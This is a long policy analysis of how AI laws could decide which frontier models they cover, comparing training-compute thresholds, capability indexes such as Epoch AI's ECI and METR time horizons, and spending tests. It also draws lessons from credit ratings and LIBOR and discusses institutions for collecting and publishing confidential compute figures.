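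Public data do not support Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models. Epoch AI's largest estimate, for Grok 4, is about half that. McCandlish's disclosure, made four days after Sacks spoke, would place some of the best models within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. An undisclosed model may have used 10^27, but outsiders cannot confirm that or McCandlish's statement.

Anthropic's claim that the lower threshold would burden it more than most companies depends on the same disclosure. If the disclosure is accurate, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would probably cover many Claude models that would otherwise be exempt. The change would make little difference to a rival whose models already exceed 10^26. But Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and system cards, so the new duties might burden it less than a company starting from nothing.

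Kahn, citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at a rate of $65 billion a year, 130 times the $500 million limit. If Anthropic and a company just above that limit spent the same amount on compliance, the smaller company would spend a share of its revenue about 130 times as large. Amodei's description therefore fits exempt start-ups but not the smallest covered companies. Outsiders cannot easily list those companies, because many private developers publish neither their AI revenue nor their research spending.

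Some supporters of stricter regulation also accuse Anthropic of protecting itself, but by making the bill too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This could also affect compute data, since evaluators with access to a developer's staff and records would be among the few outsiders able to check its figures. Anthropic's framework is stricter than its draft on this point, as it would require evaluators to certify their independence and suggests licensing them and paying them from a common fund.

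Cimino has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws and said its other disputed provisions are open to discussion. Anthropic does not treat the 10^25 threshold as permanent either. It acknowledges in the framework that training a dangerous model may come to require less compute, and suggests that legislators may then want a threshold based on what models can do.

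## Would capability data be a better basis for the law?

Capability data would work better as a second legal trigger alongside training compute than as a replacement for it. Test scores measure what worries legislators more directly than compute does, and outsiders can often collect them without a developer's records. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and its score can change when the people who calculate it revise their method.

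### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, 1.3 to 3.3 years from now a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with only 10^25 FLOP.

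That range is too wide to write into a law. To keep covering models of the same ability, a legislator would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 after two years to 2.5 × 10^25 at the slow rate, or to 2.8 × 10^24 at the fast one. The second figure is well below the European threshold. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is the best recent sign that the effect is large.

Some methods make a model more capable with very little extra training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. A refined model trained with 10^25 FLOP might perform like an unrefined one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Distillation likewise gives a small model abilities that its own compute total does not reflect.

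Developers can also use more computation during inference, when a model answers a question. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26 FLOP that answers in a single pass. No compute threshold in force covers inference.

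The best reply is that someone has to pay for inference every time a model runs. Each equal gain in accuracy tends to require multiplying inference compute, so each gain costs more than the last. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that reasoning models increased token use faster than the price of a token fell, so the price of a completed task stopped falling. A person who wants to misuse a small model on a large scale would also have to pay for inference. This cost is less of an obstacle to someone who needs only one good answer, and the obstacle may shrink. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

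### Is a leaky filter still useful?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much of a model's ability comes from how people use it. A threshold based on past models could therefore be obsolete soon after it becomes law.

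Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, because they want to use compute only as a first filter. They accept that capability tests track risk better than training compute does. "Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, also tracks risk better. For example, if a developer's methods were four times as efficient as those of a reference year, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^26. But outsiders rarely know how efficient a developer's methods are.

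This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since a closer look is little burden on their developers. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them closely. Heim and Koessler would respond by lowering the threshold or adding other measures, which they write matter more as compute becomes a worse proxy. The evidence from 2026 indicates that compute has become a worse proxy, so the two sides are closer than they were in 2024.

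Before California passed SB 53, Governor Newsom's expert group on frontier AI advised against using compute alone and favored keeping it, if at all, as a first filter (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). The group recommended choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. A law against misuse might use tests of dangerous abilities, while a law concerned with society's dependence on AI might count users.

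They also ask when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Compute is known early, and outsiders can check capability tests. Outside checks matter because an earlier AI law in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many apparently decided that it did not. The American compute thresholds also leave that decision to companies.

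Each additional measure gives companies something else to calculate and dispute, which is the obvious objection to using several. Bommasani and colleagues concede that nobody has settled which tests of risk are trustworthy enough. A capability trigger is therefore practical only if the available scores are good enough.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Single benchmarks go out of date quickly because they no longer separate the best models once those models score near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. It uses a method from school testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. If enough models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second test is.

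Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72 percent on ARC-AGI and 59 percent on WeirdML.

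Epoch AI's index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from benchmark results alone. The estimates don't depend on any assumption about how compute relates to ability, so researchers can use the index to study that relationship wherever they have independent compute figures.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

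Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded and took part in the research behind it. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses this and states that Epoch AI has full rights over the index. The code is public, so anyone can rerun the calculation on the same results, which is not possible for a compute estimate based on a rumor about chips.

### The November 2026 revision

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistics behind the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons: the new version has better-justified estimates of uncertainty, and it lets users compare models directly. For each model, it now produces a range of plausible capabilities with a probability attached to each. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90 percent interval. A regulator could use the same output to estimate how likely a model is to exceed a legal threshold.

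Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning scores to two models, so those scores have no uncertainty under this method. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its score relative to those two.

The new method is also sensitive to how perfect scores are handled. The probability distribution that Epoch AI uses for test results cannot produce exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch AI changes a perfect score to 99.9 percent before the calculation. The curve is flat near the top, so a small difference in score there means a large difference in estimated capability. A score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI, taken alone, corresponds to a capability of 178, and 99 percent corresponds to 167. The full index combines many tests, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Tim H (2026) raised the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* within two weeks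 of the revision.

Tests measure capability less precisely when models score near the maximum, even if the scores aren't perfect. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a simplified version of the index. A model that scores 50 percent on the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier would have a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A model that scores 95 percent would have a capability of 176, give or take 4.

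A model's published score can change, as GPT-6 Astra's did. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave its score as 166, then the highest on the index. When Fable 5.2 took the record a few days after the revision, Epoch AI gave Astra's score as 169. The difference may come from the new method or from new test results. Epoch AI warns that scores can shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed.

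### Crossing a legal line without changing

Suppose a law covers every model with an ECI of at least 160. Epoch AI first calculates capabilities on a raw scale and then converts them, so that its two reference models land on 130 and 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (model − Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (GPT-5 − Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Suppose a revision slightly lowers GPT-5's raw capability figure, perhaps because Epoch AI has dropped a benchmark on which GPT-5 did unusually well. This example uses invented raw figures but the real conversion.

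| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5, raw | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| The model in question, raw | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| The model's ECI | 159.6 | 161.2 |

The law now covers the model, even though the model itself is the same. Its developer would have new duties because a competitor's score from the previous year was corrected. The effect is larger for models further from the reference models. The same revision would raise a model scoring 174 by 2.3 points.

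The order of the three models stays the same, as is typical. Zhu built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores, then removed the benchmarks that models had probably seen in training. The ranking barely changed (the correlation between old and new was 0.998), but the distances between models changed enough to shift Zhu's estimate of the annual fall in AI prices by 0.49 log points, compared with a full estimate of 0.73.

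A legal threshold set at a fixed score depends on those distances. A rule that covered the ten highest-ranked models would depend mostly on their order, so a revision would affect it less. But, like a compute threshold that follows the frontier, it would stop covering a model once enough rivals overtook that model.

A legislature could instead tie the threshold to one dated version of the index, which the public code makes possible. This would work only for a while, because models eventually reach the maximum score on old benchmarks, and a frozen index would gradually stop distinguishing between strong models.

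### METR's time horizons

A score of 160 means nothing by itself. METR uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so if thresholds were set at each tenfold increase, models would cross them sooner on time horizon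 than on compute.

The two capability series broadly agree. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that both accelerated during 2024. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's latest figure. This agreement is some reassurance, but both series could overstate progress for the same reason, because developers train their models with similar tests in mind.

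Measuring longer tasks takes a lot of human time. Timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. If METR timed three people on each of 50 such tasks, it would need 4,050 hours, or about two years of one person's work. The horizon would double six or seven times in that period. With only a few very long tasks, one or two successes can change the result a great deal. Long tasks with checkable answers may also differ from most long projects, where people disagree about what a good result is.

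The result also depends on the statistics. Before working on Epoch AI's revision, Alexander Barry studied for METR how modelling assumptions affect time horizons, as he mentions in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*. The public would understand a legal threshold such as 24 hours more easily than an ECI of 160, but a revision could move a model across either one.

### Capability scores as legal triggers

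Near a legal threshold, capability scores are more precise than outsiders' compute estimates and about as precise as the compute figures developers can report. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a capability score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about six months of progress at the frontier. A compute estimate that Epoch AI labels "Confident" spans a factor of nine, or about 16 months of compute growth at the usual rate. A developer's own compute figure, within the Commission's 30 percent margin, spans a little under five months of growth.

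Timing is a more serious problem, because some duties need to start before training ends, and the finished model can't be scored until then. Developers could test partly trained versions and forecast the final score, which would give some warning, but the forecast could be wrong.

A score also depends on who has access to the model. Epoch AI can test a public model without permission, but Anthropic's three unreleased models of 2026 have scores only because Anthropic calculated them. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's public code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Its score for Fable 5.2 is 5.4 points above the public score. If a law referred only to "the ECI", people could dispute which version applied.

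Developers can train models specifically to do well on the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that this inflates some scores and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more. Private testing can inflate scores too, as happened in Chatbot Arena. A legal threshold would also tempt developers to score just below it, although that would be awkward for a company that advertised its model's results. Withholding the model from testers would be a simpler way to avoid the law. Epoch AI needs at least four usable benchmark results before it gives a model a score, and a law would have to specify what happens when there are fewer. It could presume that a model is above the threshold if its developer refuses to have it tested.

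That minimum causes a problem even when the developer cooperates. The four results must fall between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that did almost perfectly on most tests would have no score until someone wrote harder ones. Epoch AI also explained, in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that it concentrates on the most advanced models and covers smaller ones less thoroughly. A compute threshold misses small, efficient models, so a capability trigger would need better coverage of them than the index has now.

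General capability also differs from danger. A specialized model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its field, so a model expert only in designing viruses might stay below any threshold based on general capability. GPT-6 Astra led the index overall but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, which would suit a law about hacking better. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

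### Revenue and research spending

Spending is easier to check than compute or capability, at least for companies with audited accounts. A spending test also covers work that a compute threshold leaves out, such as failed experiments, models that a company never releases, and the larger models from which smaller ones are distilled. Most of a developer's research compute goes to such work.

Bommasani and colleagues are wary of tests based on a company's general size. DeepSeek built an influential model with a small organization, and some leading AI developers have few employees relative to their importance. A large bank that is only trying out AI would exceed almost any threshold for revenue or staff. Limiting the test to AI spending would exclude the bank but would still miss a small developer like DeepSeek.

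Anthropic's spending shows how quickly a spending test can become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, when it was already a leading developer. On that figure alone, it would have been under the limit it now proposes, which is $1 billion a year in research spending. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending $1 billion about every nine days. These totals include the cost of serving customers, which a test of research spending would leave out.

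Spending on AI research and development is hard to separate from a company's other spending. Auditors check a company's accounts as a whole, and "AI research and development" is a legal category that may not match any line in them. A company like Google would have to decide how much of a shared data center, or of an engineer's salary, counts. The cost of a single training run is also hard to compare between developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost threshold of $100 million, but a developer that owns its chips and one that rents them can pay very different amounts for the same run.

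| Trigger | When it is known | Who can check it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Someone with the developer's records | Efficient, distilled and heavily refined models |
| Capability index | After training | Anyone with access to the model | Specialized and unreleased models |
| Time horizon | After training, once someone has timed people on the tasks | A few specialist evaluators | Abilities outside the tested tasks |
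| AI revenue or spending | At the end of the accounting year | Auditors | Small developers with strong models |
| Number of users | After release | The developer, if the model is not open | Dangerous models that few people use |

### Combining triggers

A law that combines these measures can require developers to meet all of them, which narrows its coverage, or any one of them, which widens it. Anthropic's framework narrows coverage by adding financial tests to its compute threshold. This protects small firms, but it cannot cover a capable model trained with little compute.

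A law can cover capable models trained below its compute threshold only if it sets an alternative condition, such as 10^26 FLOP or a high capability score. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. The EU AI Act already allows something similar. Besides the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, its Annex XIII lets the Commission consider test results, training costs and energy use, or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that meets no numerical threshold. The American state laws define a frontier model by compute alone.

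The alternative condition brings back the problem of revisions, but a legislature could limit that problem by covering a model only when the whole 90 percent interval for its score is above the line. With a line at 160 and an interval of 3 points either way, a model would need a score above 163 to be covered. The model in the example would stay outside the law at both 159.6 and 161.2, so the revision would not change its status. At the frontier's current pace, the margin would delay coverage by two to three months.

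## What institutions could keep the data open and reliable?

Whichever measure a law uses, someone has to collect the figures, check them and decide how much to publish. For training compute, outsiders depend on Epoch AI's estimates, and regulators depend on developers' own calculations. Financial regulators also relied on numbers from private companies for decades. After the 2007–2009 crisis, they had to replace two of the most important ones, credit ratings and the LIBOR interest rate.

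### Credit ratings in financial rules

A credit rating is a private agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. American regulators used ratings to decide which investments were safe enough for the firms they supervised. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) gives the example of national banks, which could buy a security if recognized agencies had put it in one of their top four grades. During the financial crisis, the agencies suddenly downgraded many securities they had rated highly. Critics argued that investors had taken the rules as official approval of the ratings and stopped doing their own checks.

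In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. It also removed them from some laws. Section 939 of the Dodd-Frank Act, for example, replaces the phrase "not of investment grade" in a banking law with a reference to standards set by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a public body.

Some regulators hoped to replace credit ratings with a single new measure that, like ratings, would work for every kind of security, adjust as risks changed and be easy to use. Nobody found one. Most agencies instead told banks and investors to judge for themselves whether a borrower had "adequate capacity" to repay, or met a similar standard, and still let them consult ratings as one piece of evidence among several.

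The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) finished removing references to credit ratings from its rules only in June 2023, with its sixth set of changes, according to the SEC's *Statement on Removing References of Credit Ratings from Regulation M*. For ordinary bonds, the last set replaced ratings with a limit on the borrower's probability of default. Firms calculate this probability with credit risk models. Lizarraga (2023), then a commissioner, expected the models to reduce evasion and manipulation.

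In 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage securities and instead paid two investment firms, Pimco and BlackRock, to assess the risk. *Replacing Ratings* (Becker and Opp, 2013) found no evidence that anyone exploited the new system for trading. But the change spared insurers a large increase in required capital, which would have roughly quadrupled for these securities under the old ratings. Replacing a measure can therefore loosen a rule even if the new measure is sound.

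For most other investments, insurance regulators still use ratings. In *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) admit that the regulators have relied on rating agencies "with no oversight" and describe a new check. Staff can challenge a rating they find unreasonable, but they can ask regulators to set it aside only if their own assessment differs from it by at least three grades.

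### How regulators replaced LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to show what it cost banks to borrow without collateral. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, panels of banks submitted their own figures for seven lengths of loan in five currencies. The Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) estimates that $400 trillion of financial contracts once referred to these rates.

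A bank could gain or lose money on LIBOR, an interest rate that its own submission helped to set. Traders' efforts to influence the rate became one of the biggest scandals to come out of the financial crisis, according to PBS's *UK Supreme Court quashes 2 bank traders' convictions* (2025). The UK Supreme Court overturned two traders' convictions because their trials had been unfair.

The FCA began regulating LIBOR in April 2013. The rate's administrator set up an oversight committee, and each bank had to make a senior executive responsible for its submissions. In *The future of LIBOR*, a speech given as head of the FCA, Bailey (2017) credited these reforms with greatly improving governance. But the reforms could not supply missing data. For one of the rates, about a dozen banks submitted figures every business day, relying on "expert judgement" because together they had made only fifteen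 loans or deposits of a suitable size in all of 2016.

Bailey argued that even the best-run benchmark cannot measure a market that barely exists, and that rates based on judgment are easier to manipulate. The FCA could force banks to keep submitting figures only for a limited time. It persuaded them to continue until the end of 2021 so that users could prepare for a replacement.

SONIA, which the Bank of England calculates from actual overnight loans, replaced LIBOR for loans in pounds. The FCA's *Interest rate benchmark reform* gives an average of 370 transactions a day for SONIA, compared with about two a day that could have supported the most widely used sterling LIBOR rate. The Bank collects the data from all relevant firms, so nobody has to choose a panel. The last LIBOR rates ended on 30 September 2024, more than eleven years after regulation began.

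### Where the comparison fails

Compute data should be easier to fix than LIBOR was, because every training run leaves chip logs and bills, while the banks behind LIBOR had too few loans to measure. A public body could collect these logs and bills from all large developers, much as the Bank of England collects records of loans. Epoch AI's staff use judgment only because they can't see the records, and they have less to gain from a particular estimate than a bank did. A developer's notice to the European Commission is closer to a LIBOR submission, since the developer reports on itself and the figure affects its legal duties.

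SONIA is an average, so it hides each bank's loans and dilutes the effect of a false report. Regulators cannot average compute in the same way, because a compute threshold applies to one model's total. Loans are also clearly defined, while people still disagree about which operations count as training.

Epoch AI's compute estimates differ from credit ratings more than they resemble them. Under the old rules, a rating agency's opinion could determine whether a bank was allowed to buy a bond. No compute law gives an Epoch AI estimate that power, because the law depends on the developer's actual compute. The American remedy for ratings was to let firms make their own assessments, which wouldn't help much here because developers in California already do that.

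Both cases show that a number is hard to remove from the law once people depend on it. Bailey noted that Swiss firms began serious work on replacing an older interest rate only after they knew when it would end. In California, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers plan for changing the measure behind a threshold as well as the threshold's value. A compute law could set an expiry date for its threshold, so that legislators would have to decide whether compute was still the right measure.

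### A nonprofit with several funders

The smallest reform would be to keep Epoch AI, or a similar group, and give it steadier funding. Several governments could make five- or ten-year grants alongside private donors, with a limit on any one donor's share. There is no known proposal to fund compute data this way, though one may exist. The nearest is *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), which recommends public funding for independent groups that study how people use AI. It warns that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives.

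A limit on each donor's share would take time to meet. Coefficient Giving has provided about 96 percent of the money on Epoch AI's list of donations, so the other donors' total would have to grow to about 24 times its current size before Coefficient Giving's share fell to half.

Public funding would also make the group depend on governments that use its data to regulate. Long-term grants from several countries would reduce that dependence, because no single government could quickly punish the group for an estimate it disliked. In return, funders could ask for a public log of every revised estimate, which Epoch AI doesn't publish now.

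More money would let the group make more thorough estimates, but it would still have no right to see a developer's records, so its estimates for the most secretive companies might improve very little.

### A register run by a regulator

A regulator can require developers to hand over the records. Erben and colleagues propose most of what a European register of models would need, although they don't describe such a register. They want developers to notify the authority three to four weeks before training starts, when it ends, and when the model is final. The notice would cover the length of training, the number and type of chips, their expected utilization, and the model's basic design.

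They also suggest that regulators keep a database of large chip clusters and their owners. If a company had a huge cluster but had never declared a large model, the regulator would know to question the company.

A register could combine the notices, with one entry per model and a single definition of compute. It could also borrow the insurance regulators' method for disputes. The regulator would accept a developer's figure unless its own calculation differed by more than a fixed margin, such as the 30 percent the European Commission already allows.

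Erben and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving the authority a research budget. A register would show how much compute developers used but not how much their algorithms had improved, so the authority might pay for experiments to measure the improvement.

The main weakness of a government register is that the government can close it. President Trump ended the US federal reporting duty by rescinding a single executive order. A regulator also has an interest in the results, because the number of models above a threshold determines its workload. If the same office keeps the data and recommends the threshold, outsiders will want some way to check its count.

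### A statistical office

National statistical offices already collect confidential figures from companies. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Office for National Statistics as a model for data on AI use. The office can require businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017, and payment companies also send it aggregated data. No known proposal would give such an office the job of measuring training compute. It could do so with a quarterly survey of every company that owns or rents more than a certain number of advanced chips.

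Statistical offices usually promise to use each company's answers only for statistics. If such an office collected the compute data, developers would have less reason to understate their compute, since their answers could not trigger legal duties. Many offices also have legal protection against ministers who want to change or delay a release.

Under the same promise, the office could not tell a regulator that a developer had misclassified its model. A survey would therefore be most useful to legislators choosing a threshold or estimating how many models it will cover. The regulator would still need its own way to obtain figures for enforcement.

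### An international body

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. The institutes would first run evaluations and agree on safeguards. Later they would monitor whether countries followed the safeguards and try out data center inspections.

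Under Belfield's plan, auditors would receive detailed but anonymized reports on how the largest data centers were being used. They might also send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be running undeclared training, though the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. To encourage countries to take part, a related agreement would allow only those that followed the safeguards to import the most advanced chips.

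Belfield designed this plan mainly to find secret training runs, not to inform the public, and expects that such institutions could take decades to build. The plan also depends on the most capable models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, and Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests that they have.

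The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, compiles statistics that its members collect. It could start with the smaller task of combining their compute figures, once they have some. There is no known proposal for this either.

The United Nations has formed an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says that the panel's function is still unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN might have jeopardized its role. The panel could review evidence on thresholds, but governments or developers would have to supply any confidential figures.

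### A measuring standard from industry

An industry body could improve the data without holding any, by writing a standard for which operations to count, how to handle chips that work with different number formats, and which logs to keep. Two companies with identical training runs should then report the same total. The European Commission's guidelines don't yet ensure this for reinforcement learning. We know of no proposal for an industry-run standard of this kind.

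*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes the closest scheme. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between different uses, and outside auditors would verify the reports. The aim is to let others check whether a company has slowed its work on more capable models.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the steps:

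1. The company logs all the computing it does, including the type of chip, the hours and who started the job.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs by purpose.
3. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the share that went to each purpose, with an estimate of the error.
4. An auditor checks the report, and the company faces penalties if it has misreported.

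Dean and Larsen think a determined company could cheat the basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be well within the Commission's 30 percent margin, although their figure is for shares of a company's compute, not one model's total. In their description, the log doesn't have to record which model a training job was for. If the log included this, an auditor could add up the hours for each model and check its training compute.

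Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plan to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set standards for their internal controls in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Those standards could require compute logs. But if developers write the measuring rules alone, they can leave out whatever is inconvenient to count. Requiring a regulator to approve the standard before companies use it for reports required by law could reduce that risk.

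### A scientific society

Bommasani argues that AI policy has ways to produce and summarize evidence but no established way for scientists to work out what they agree on. Bommasani proposes giving this task to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. The example used is thresholds, because researchers disagree sharply about them.

NeurIPS would start with small trials. A working group could meet during the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track could publish surveys of scientists' views and studies that reconcile conflicting evidence. NeurIPS could also hold debates and poll researchers before and after the conference.

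The model for this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose its experts and define its scope, and the experts then try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. A NeurIPS group working this way might conclude that a 10^26 threshold was "likely" to miss certain dangerous models, with the meaning of "likely" fixed in advance.

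The IPCC issues a major report roughly every five years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs would become about 3,000 times bigger between reports. A yearly statement from NeurIPS would come out much more often, though still less often than the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend.

NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for funding. Bommasani thinks it can manage this with rules on conflicts of interest, like those it uses when researchers review one another's papers. The conference has no confidential figures, which is a harder problem for compute thresholds. It could help legislators interpret the evidence, but they would still lack much of the evidence on leading models.

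### How to publish confidential figures

Secrecy can weaken a figure that the law relies on. Institutional Investor describes a 2026 study in which three Columbia Business School professors examined private credit ratings, which only the issuer and a few investors can see. These ratings still determine how much capital American life insurers must hold. The insurers' privately rated investments have grown from $46 billion to $481 billion. The professors found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to run into trouble as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded them less often.

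The study estimates that insurers should hold $4.5 billion more capital each year, about 0.6 percent of life insurers' total capital of $753 billion. KBRA's *Private Credit*, a reply from a rating agency with a stake in the matter, calls the result much more modest than the study implies. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a confidential compute figure is right just because a regulator has it.

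A public body can publish useful information without revealing the exact figure. There is no known detailed plan for doing this with training compute, but official statisticians use several methods that would suit it.

The simplest option is for a regulator to publish a range for a model's training compute, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is only 3.3 times the bottom, compared with nine times for an Epoch AI estimate labeled "Confident." If the ranges begin and end at legal thresholds, anyone can see which laws apply. However, rivals who knew a model's number of parameters could use the range to work out the amount of training data to within about a factor of three. A model close to a threshold would also need a note that its figure was uncertain.

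Delayed release relies on secrets becoming less sensitive over time. If leading training runs grew fivefold a year, a two-year-old record run would be a twenty-fifth the size of a new one, and its exact total would probably reveal little about the developer's current plans. The delayed figure would come too late to help decide whether a new model was covered, so a regulator could publish the band at once and the exact total later. Insurance regulators plan something similar for ratings they set aside, with an anonymized summary within 45 days. They will also mark the ratings concerned, so a determined reader might be able to match a summary to its rating.

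Aggregates work well for SONIA because it draws on many transactions, but AI has far fewer large developers. If only two companies had trained models above 10^26 FLOP and an office published their combined compute, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Regular updates could also reveal individual figures. If the total rose from 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP for 12 models in June to 3.2 × 10^27 for 13 in July, anyone could work out that the new model had used 2 × 10^26. Publishing only the number of models in each compute band would reveal much less and would still help a legislator choose a threshold.

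Vetted researchers could see more than the public. Stein and colleagues recommend this kind of access for data on AI use. Researchers who study training compute would work on the register's computers, and staff would check their results before release. Replacing the models' names with codes would not be enough to hide their identities, because a researcher who needed test scores could recognize each model from its scores.

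Comparing Epoch AI's estimates with the true figures would be one of the most useful projects. A researcher could publish the average error for each confidence label without revealing any model's compute. Others could study how compute relates to capability without using compute figures inferred from test scores. Both questions are hard to answer from public data alone.

### One model as three people would see it

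Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula. Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and synthetic data add 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip logs show 44 million H100-hours at 41 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, which gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results differ by about 2 percent.

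| Part of the record | Regulator | Vetted researcher | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and developer | Named | Named, on a secure system | Named |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP by operations; 6.4 × 10^25 by chips | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
| Share from pre-training | 76 percent | About three quarters | Withheld |
| Parameters and tokens | 200 billion active; 40 trillion | Withheld | Withheld |
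| Chip use | 44 million H100-hours, with logs and bills | Withheld | Withheld |
| Definition used | EU AI Act | EU AI Act | EU AI Act |
| Type of check | Full inspection report | "Records inspected" | "Records inspected" |
| Exact total available | At once | After approval of the project | After two years |

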